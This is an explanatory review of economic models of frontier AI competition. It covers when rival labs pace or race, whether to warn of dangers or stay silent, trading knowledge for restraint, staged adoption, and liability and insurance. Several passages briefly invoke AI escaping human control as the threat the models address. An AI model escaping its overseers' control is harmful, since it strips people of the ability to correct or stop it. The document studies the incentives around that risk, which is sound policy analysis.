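Pacing means slowing or pausing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Several heads of AI companies endorsed it in September 2026. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when two firms that care only about profit would pace without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β.

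The calculation is simplest when the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If two firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and both race, their profits grow at α − β a year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, and the firms prefer joint pacing when the hazard is at least that high. For example, if g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year when both race and 5% when both pace, so the firms prefer joint pacing once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

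That threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits. At a hazard of 4% a year, both would prefer to race, even though ten years of racing would carry a 33% chance of disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

Preferring joint pacing is not enough to bring it about. What a firm does also depends on what it expects from its rival, which brings in a second cutoff at (1 − g)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, that cutoff is 15% a year:

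| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Race; level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% a year | Pace; racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

The 5% cutoff matches the joint preference because either firm can abandon pacing and secure at least what it would earn if both raced. The other cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. That firm loses profit at the full rate α for each unit of capability it forgoes, with no offsetting gain from a slower rival. Between the cutoffs, two firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants, even though each sees everything the other does.

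In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader that slows down therefore gives up its entire lead for safety, and the two firms then follow the threshold together. This is a poor plan for a developer that wants to stay in front. A leader in the model also slows down only if it is not too far past the threshold. Otherwise it would lose too much growth while waiting, and its existing systems would remain dangerous throughout the pause. The leader is therefore least willing to stop when it has gone furthest beyond what safety research can handle.

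A leading developer may choose not to slow down even when doing so would reduce its profits only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a slightly more capable firm faces a rival that will race regardless. The firm races from the start because pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again would lower its expected profits by about 1.5%.

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with a constant hazard, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6% a year. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost the firms' top speed.

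### Hidden leads and slow detection

Firms often have more capable systems in-house than the public can see. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during a lag of length L builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but both firms have the same top speed, so the lead is permanent. If g is 0.5, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead of three months of development at full speed.

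Pacing is still possible if firms can hide their progress for a while. With the same values of α and β as before and profits discounted at 15% a year, the formula allows a lag of about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year if it is 6%, and almost six years if it is 10%. Hidden progress therefore threatens pacing most when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms could shorten the lag by letting outsiders track their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators such as METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

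A firm in this model can pause and later resume, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) a firm that stops can't restart. In that paper, the danger comes from building more advanced technology and ends when both firms stop, though they keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Firms that can resume at any time lack this assurance, so they can get stuck in a race that both would like to end.

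Stopping permanently also has a drawback, because the firm can no longer threaten to restart if its rival takes advantage, as it could if it had only paused. If the hazard is constant and lower than α, a firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing. Neither firm then wants to stop, even when both would be better off if they stopped together.

The race can also continue because firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, if detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for too long before its rival noticed. In the paper's numerical example, this equilibrium exists only if the average detection delay is more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster. The example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with a hazard twice as large as the growth in profit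 from a firm's own progress.

Better monitoring can backfire if firms suspect that a rival might never stop. A firm that would have stopped on an agreed date may prefer to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the firms can no longer agree to stop together once the average news delay falls below about 2.3 times the average time until a disaster. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on its rival to follow only if the delay is below about 0.6 times that average. Between these values, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

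### What one lab's restraint achieves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a leader that pauses can remove all of it until a rival passes the threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets every lab contribute to the hazard. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value.

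Gan works out how much safer one more month of delay has to make development before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazard rates over the takeoff period. If a common rule set the pace for all the labs, they would together accept a month that lowered this sum by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points, made up of:

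- 0.25 points for the delay in its own profits
- 0.5 points because it bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates (the externality)
- 7.5 points because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize

The consequences for risk are large:

| Scenario | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
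| A common rule sets every lab's pace | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab adopts the pace of the 69-month rule and the others respond | Differs between labs | 57% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the contest for the prize to be just strong enough to make the labs race that fast, so the 7.5 points are the remainder after the other two causes, not a measurement of real competition.

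The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest also depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard it creates will take more risk for the same prize. These figures assume that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, they fall to 69% and 20%.

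When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The unilateral slowdown achieves only about 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because the other labs still create their own hazard and still want to beat each other. If the prize were smaller relative to what the labs keep regardless of who wins, however, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

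A pledge by all three labs would hold only if it were binding, because each lab could gain by breaking it. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord on safety audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord lets each company decide how fast to move.

Devoting more compute to safety without agreeing on speed also reduces risk less than one might expect. If every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs race harder. They raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same share of compute for safety under a common rule, it would be 4%.

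Delay is useful in this model only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. If it did not grow, a slower takeoff would just mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. The labs would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement about whether danger deters racing comes from how much of the danger one developer can remove by holding back.

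| Model | Effect of one player's restraint on the danger | Effect of greater danger on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | None, because the rival deploys anyway | None, or a faster race if each side thinks it is the safer one |
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes the added danger if the rival also holds back | Makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual acceleration stays possible |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with reversible pauses | A leader's pause can remove it until a rival passes the safety threshold | Makes pacing possible and eventually rules out unconditional racing |
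| Gan | Removes that lab's own part, and rivals may slow down or speed up | Slows the labs if waiting makes later systems safer |

The models also differ in what a developer loses by coming second. In Tan's model it loses nearly everything, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it keeps earning. A firm that still has earnings to lose has more reason to avoid a disaster.

Which assumptions fit depends on the danger. If the main worry is that the most capable system will escape control, the leader's own pace matters most, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Several developers had the hacking abilities of 2026 at once, which is closer to Gan's case, so a leader that slowed down alone would have left most of the risk in place. Tan's model fits a developer that is certain its rival is about to deploy something decisive, but leaders have an incentive to claim such certainty, and acting on it can provoke the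 rival into deploying. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that could have paced will race because each expects the other to.

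## Models of warnings, secrecy and shared knowledge

When a developer discovers a danger before its rivals do, it can prevent harm only if it warns the people who can guard against it. Software companies, for example, cannot fix a flaw they don't know about. But rivals that hear the warning learn that the developer has a system able to reveal the danger, and they may speed up to match it. A developer trying to preempt harm therefore has to decide whom to warn and guess what its rivals will conclude.

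### Whether to warn or stay silent

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models one laboratory, one rival and a possible accident that would hurt both. Events happen in this order:

1. The laboratory tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has passed a milestone that the rival could still match. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often.
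2. If it has proof, it learns how much a warning would cost to prepare, for example to check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. It then warns or stays silent. It cannot issue a false warning.
3. Defenders respond to a warning, which makes an accident less likely.
4. The rival sees whether there was a warning. It keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which makes an accident more likely.

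A rival that hears a laboratory's warning has reason to slow down, because the danger is real and rushing is riskier than it thought. It also has reason to speed up, because the laboratory is probably advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. If the lead looked insurmountable, evidence of the laboratory's progress would discourage the rival instead. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose if the rival speeds up, so it withholds its findings more often than a less advanced laboratory with the same evidence.

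If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that a warning would be poor evidence of progress. Chasing the sender would then no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after some warnings and ignores others, unless the laboratories' reward for warning is very large.

### A numerical example

Ding illustrates the result with these values:

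| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the test reveals a danger (p) | 20% |
| Chance that the laboratory is advanced if there is a danger (q), or if there is not (q₀) | 70%, 10% |
| Rival's gain from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced (v_H), or if it is not (v_L) | 10, 0 |
| Rival's cost of speeding up (c), and the extra cost if there is a danger (h) | 3, 3 |
| Laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up, when advanced (K_H) and when not (K_L) | 3, 1 |
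| Laboratory's cost of warning | Between 0 and 12 (C), all values equally likely |
| Chance of an accident with a danger, and without one | 10%, 2% |
| Reduction in that chance from a warning (σ) | 3 percentage points |
| Increase if the rival speeds up, with a danger (d₁) and without one (d₀) | 4 points, 1 point |
| Loss from an accident to the laboratory (L_A) and to the rival (L_B) | 25, 100 |

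The costs are consistent with the accident risks. The rival's cost c is a direct cost of 2 plus 100 × 1%, which makes 3, and h is 100 × 3% = 3. When the rival speeds up, either kind of laboratory loses 25 × 4% = 1 from the added accident risk, and an advanced one also loses 2 commercially.

The model requires that the rival not speed up without news. Speeding up is worth 10% × 10 − 3 = −2 to the rival if there is no danger and 70% × 10 − 6 = 1 if there is. The expected value is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4, so the rival keeps to its planned pace. After a warning, it gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. The model also requires that this threshold, u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L), lie between 0 and 1 and that K_H be larger than K_L, and both conditions hold. C must also exceed b + K_H, where b is the laboratory's reward for warning, so b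 has to stay below 9.

The reward b is the value to the laboratory of a less likely accident, 25 × 3% = 0.75, plus any outside reward s. Ding proves that there is only one equilibrium in which laboratories sometimes warn. Because q is above u here, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability x = b/b†, or with certainty if b exceeds b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 3 + 3.6 = 6.6.

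An advanced laboratory warns if its cost is below b − K_H·x, and a less advanced one if its cost is below b − K_L·x. The outside reward then changes the outcome as follows:

| Outside reward (s) | Advanced laboratories that warn of a danger | Less advanced laboratories that warn | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
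| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The risk without any warnings is 3.6%, so none of these rewards changes it much. Most tests reveal no danger, and most laboratories that find one stay silent.

### Why outside rewards can backfire

If preventing the accident is the laboratory's only reward, its voluntary warnings always lower accident risk. Preparing a warning takes resources and may reduce the laboratory's lead, so it warns only if it expects an accident to become less likely even after the rival has responded. Formally, L_A(σ − d₁x) must be at least as large as the value of the resources and lead it expects to give up. Since that value is positive, σ must be greater than d₁x, which means that defenders remove more risk than the rival is expected to add.

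This guarantee can fail if laboratories receive publicity, subsidies or legal protection for reporting, because they may then warn for the sake of the reward. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If publicity was part of the motive, the guarantee would not apply to that warning.

A moderate reward can still help, because a laboratory ignores most of the harm that an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely without one. In the example, a reward of 1.725 lowers the risk most, and warnings raise the risk when the reward is above 4.2. An official who checked only the quality of published warnings would miss this change, because 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories at any reward up to 5.85, even though the rival speeds up after more of them as the reward rises.

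Even without outside rewards, the guarantee fails if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people. Laboratories can also stay silent when a rival's haste adds more risk than defenders remove, as in the example. If every laboratory expects the rival to speed up after any warning, none of them warns, so none learns whether that expectation was right. Ding excludes this outcome by also assuming that the rival would attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced laboratory, which has less to lose, but a real rival might attribute it to a more advanced one.

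There is little evidence on how strongly AI companies react to a warning alone. Ding finds nothing in the public record showing whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement was also more than a warning, because it included test results that directly revealed progress. Companies do react to news of progress. For example, OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

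### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Developers also learn about each other's progress from product launches, leaks and spying. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. They build on a model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each side can improve its performance by giving up safety. Their version is a race between two states in which luck also matters. If one state's performance is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead produces a win. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

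Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by trading a little safety for performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving an existing technology.

They compare three situations:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither state knows even its own capability, so neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. This is always at least as safe as private information.
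- **Private information.** Each state knows only its own capability. The danger comes mostly from weak states, which take risks because they expect to be behind.
- **Public information.** Each state knows both capabilities. If the gap is wide, cutting corners is unlikely to change the result, so both can afford to be careful. If the gap is narrow, both cut corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

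Whether openness is safer than secrecy overall depends on how decisive the race is. In one simulation, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. As a race becomes less decisive, two states that know they are close soon restore their precautions, because cutting corners gains them little. Under secrecy, weak states become careful more slowly.

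Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so reliable information about the gap might have prevented much of the build-up. Sputnik's launch, in the same month as the boast, revealed that the satellite race was close. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but put its first satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and the missile case involves deception as well as secrecy.

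The leading AI developers seem closely matched, which would make openness dangerous if their race were decisive. But a race with no finish line has no single prize that a small lead could win. The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, as they do when several developers have the same capability, each side keeps less of the benefit of its own caution and becomes less careful. If both sides' precautions matter equally and hostility is 0.9, the formula for unknown capabilities gives a safety level 45% lower than in the basic model, unless precautions were already complete.

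Each state in this model chooses once, so it cannot use what it learns about its rival to reward restraint. It also cannot decide what to reveal. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can do both.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can offer to share some of its knowledge with a laggard if the laggard stays out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse such a pact and compare it to the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them and helps them use nuclear energy safely.

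In their model, two states add to their knowledge of AI through research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but testing new technology sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One discovery, which nobody can identify in advance, will turn out to be transformative AI, and the state that makes it gains a lasting advantage.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems. If either breaks the pact, they race from then on.

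When the rewards for winning are high, *The IAEA Solution* shows that the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example:

| Laggard's distance behind | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard breaks the pact, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
| 2 discoveries | Both keep the pact |
| 3 or more discoveries | The leader breaks the pact, because the laggard no longer threatens it |

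Higher stakes can make the pact easier to keep. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm to the loser in each period from 4 to 1 in this example, the laggard is willing to give up however far behind it is, but the leader no longer shares anything because it has less to fear from a race. The middle range also disappears if ordinary discoveries become so valuable that both sides insist on doing their own research. If those discoveries are worth very little, a laggard far enough behind drops out without a pact.

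Paying a laggard to stop research can work less well than sharing discoveries with it. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this will not agree. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The agreement can survive even when the laggard could do research in secret, provided that transformative AI is far off or accidents are harmful enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms find it harder to slow down together when they can hide a lead.

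The nuclear treaty gives the idea some support. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading weapons technology. States without weapons objected, and the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But security guarantees also helped limit the spread of weapons, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons. An AI pact could have the same problem, since discoveries that make a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

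Safety knowledge can be hard to transfer. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) finds that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic nuclear safety and security technologies between 1961 and 1963. Sharing more complex technologies requires trust, because scientists must work together closely enough to pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets.

Sharing everything would work differently, because it would remove the lead. The three laboratories in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research created. In practice, laboratories keep some findings private and publish others late. Gan's model is about AI escaping control, whereas publishing a method for breaking into computers would give it to attackers as well as to rival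 laboratories.

### Public warnings, confidential reports and silence

A laboratory can avoid alerting its rival by reporting a danger to defenders in confidence. Such a report may reach fewer of them. Suppose that in Haotian Ding's example the outside reward is 3.25 and a confidential report gives two-thirds of the protection of a public warning. The model then gives these results:

| Available channels | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
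|---|---|---|
| Public only | 61% | −0.024 |
| Confidential only | No public warnings | −0.125 |
| Both | 8% | −0.159 |

With both channels open, advanced laboratories can switch to confidential reports. If the rival often sped up after public warnings, they would all switch, and the remaining public warnings would come from laboratories not worth chasing. The rival therefore reacts much less often, and laboratories of both kinds report more of what they find. (Another equilibrium, with the results in the middle row, is also possible, in which nobody uses the public channel.)

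Confidentiality is worth less when outside rewards are small, because the rival then seldom reacts to a public warning. With a reward of 3.25, a confidential channel on its own matches a public one if it gives about 15% of the protection, but with no reward it has to give about 73%.

The difference is even larger if the law requires laboratories to report every danger they find. Public reporting would make the rival speed up every time and raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points. Confidential reporting that protected defenders equally well would lower the risk by 0.6 points.

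In December 2026 American companies and officials used both channels. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had told the public that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

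The government could not have solved this problem in secret, because everyone who relies on the weak cryptography has to replace it. The two companies expect to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, which makes it harder for rivals to judge how advanced the two companies are. But any rival now knows that AI can find such weaknesses.

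Public warnings can also cause alarm, which Ding's model omits. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets. The model also leaves out attackers, who read public warnings too. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. That gives attackers less information, but also makes it harder for the owners of those systems to decide what to replace first.

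Staying silent about a weakness avoids alarm and gives rivals and attackers no clues, but it protects people only until someone else finds the same weakness. Nobody else can find it in Ding's model, but in the cryptography case two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so neither company's silence could have kept the danger secret.

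## Models of correcting harm after release

A developer can warn people only about dangers it has found. Some harms appear only after many people have used a product, often in ways its developer did not foresee. The case for containment is strongest for these harms, because longer testing may delay the product's benefits without revealing the harm.

### Learning about harm through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a regulator who decides how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. Nobody knows at first whether the AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so the regulator is certain to find out under full adoption and cannot find out under a ban.

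Suppose that using an AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that a harmful AI also does damage of 4, and that the chance of harm is 28%. A regulator who could not learn from the release would ban the AI, because the expected damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. But if the regulator can withdraw the AI later, full adoption brings an expected net loss of 0.12 in the first period, followed by a 72% chance that the AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second. The total expected gain is 0.60. With these numbers, immediate release is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm, compared with 25% if nobody learned from it.

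If people cannot stop using the AI once they adopt it, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.24. The best choice is then to let about 43% of potential users adopt it in the first period, which gives an expected gain of only 0.03. A wider release would be more likely to reveal the harm, but it would also leave more people unable to stop using the AI.

Early release has no such advantage if laboratory tests can find the harm. Gans expects these tests to work best for products that behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it, and worst when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A short trial of AI in schools might show that it makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but not show new ways of learning that take years to develop. A regulator who relied on the trial could block a product that does more good than harm. A trial can also make a harmful product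 look safe, such as a social media algorithm that does damage only when most people use it.

Containment can discourage harmless products too. Gans cites research showing that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

### Releasing early to beat a rival

In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms decide when to release their products, whereas the regulator in Gans's model controls all adoption. Each firm can release its product now or first spend a period on beta testing, which means running limited trials. Beta tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as it is on the market, and the firm then withdraws it.

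In a simple example, a firm with no rival earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays 4 in liability for an unsafe one. If it could sell for only one period, it would release the product when the chance of its being unsafe was below 20%. With two equally important periods, it can keep selling a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, so immediate release is profitable up to a 33% risk. If beta tests catch 80% of unsafe products, the firm releases immediately when the risk is below 24%, tests first when it is between 24% and 56%, and never releases when it is higher. Tests that catch less than half of unsafe products would not change its decision.

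The firm chooses the timing that is best for society if it pays for the same share of the total harm as it receives of the total benefit. For example, if customers gain 2 for every 1 of profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious.

Competition can lead firms to release too early even when liability is set correctly. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, for example because data from its users has improved the product. Both firms can then release early in a "race to the bottom", although their combined profits would be higher if both waited.

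Suppose that each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, liability is 4.5, and beta tests are perfect. Releasing now brings an expected loss of 0.1 in the first period and reveals nothing that the tests would not. But a firm that releases first keeps 65% of the market if both products turn out to be safe:

| Relation between the two products | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from being first | Result |
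|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks | 64% | 0.096 | Each firm releases early only if it expects the other to |
| Identical risks | 80% | 0.120 | Both firms release early whatever they expect |

Similar systems make a race more likely because a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, which makes being first worth more. When the risks are unrelated, the firms can still race out of fear of missing out. If both release, they share the market and therefore the first-period loss, so each expects to lose only 0.05.

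Similarity between systems can also make firms wait. If two systems have the same flaws and beta tests are poor, a rival's release is the best test available, so each firm wants the other to go first. In one version of the model, liability equals one period's profit and the first firm keeps 75% of the market. Races are the main problem when the chance of an unsafe product is between 50% and 60%, and waiting for each other is the main problem between 60% and 73%. Above 73%, neither firm releases early, and their combined profits would not be higher if one did.

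Choi and colleagues call the waiting "insufficient entry" because it lowers the firms' combined profits, but the public may still benefit from it. If the two periods matter equally and a disaster would do enough damage, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

They propose public support for open-weight models, which would give customers alternatives and so reduce the advantage of being first. However, they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. The proposal could therefore weaken the race but also remove the main means of containment. They also suggest regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, where policymakers can do little about the causes of the race.

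### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can let a technology spread sector by sector instead of releasing it everywhere at once or banning it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how fast it should spread when some sectors could not stop using it after a disaster.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using AI at that point cannot switch back. The damage in each sector is one to five times its output. Every year without a disaster is evidence that AI is safe, so the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt AI first in the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6%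 a year.

If AI raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long future of rapid growth. This holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what AI produces there; otherwise, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology as time passes, even if it barely uses it. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people might learn more from early use. If Gans is right that some harms appear only when a technology is used, decades of slow adoption would be much less reassuring than Acemoglu and Lensman's example suggests.

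In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy, so a sector that should wait might be among the first to adopt. A uniform tax on using AI would slow every sector down but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors use AI freely while high-damage sectors wait until AI has a record of safety.

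A regulatory sandbox relies on containment where mistakes would do little damage and restricts use elsewhere. This is harder to do with a general-purpose model, which people can use in every sector on the day it is released, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

### Liability after harm and safety rules before it

Liability makes companies pay for harm afterwards, while safety rules tell them what to do beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between them:

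| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows much more than the regulator | The regulator knows about as much as the company |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify the company and prove their case | The harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
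| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases reach court | Checking compliance costs less than holding trials |

AI developers usually know their own systems better than any regulator, which favours liability, but severe harms from AI could be hard to trace and too large for developers to pay for, which is a reason to have rules as well. Shavell's formal model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), allows for both problems. In the model, regulators choose the wrong level of safety because they lack knowledge, and companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. It finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

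Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) concerns companies that are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay what they owe. For illustration, suppose a company has assets of $100 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A precaution costing $2 million would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $5 million, so taking it would benefit society overall. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so the precaution saves it only $0.5 million in expected payments. If victims would win compensation only half the time, the saving falls to $0.25 million.

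A law could require the company to hold more assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and can weaken it otherwise. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $1 billion and could check for the precaution would lower the fair premium from $10 million to $5 million if the company took it, so the company would spend the $2 million. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would save nothing by taking the precaution. Both requirements can also exclude small companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

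### Insurance for frontier AI

Insurers also need a reason to reduce harm instead of just charging for it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs their influence on safety against moral hazard, the loss of caution that comes from having someone else pay. Insurers can counter moral hazard by making the company bear part of each loss, inspecting its work, charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. But some insurers have underpriced their policies to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information.

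Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm bystanders, who cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. Executives may also be overconfident about disasters they have never seen. Trout finds both problems in frontier AI, along with a race for market share that draws investment away from safety.

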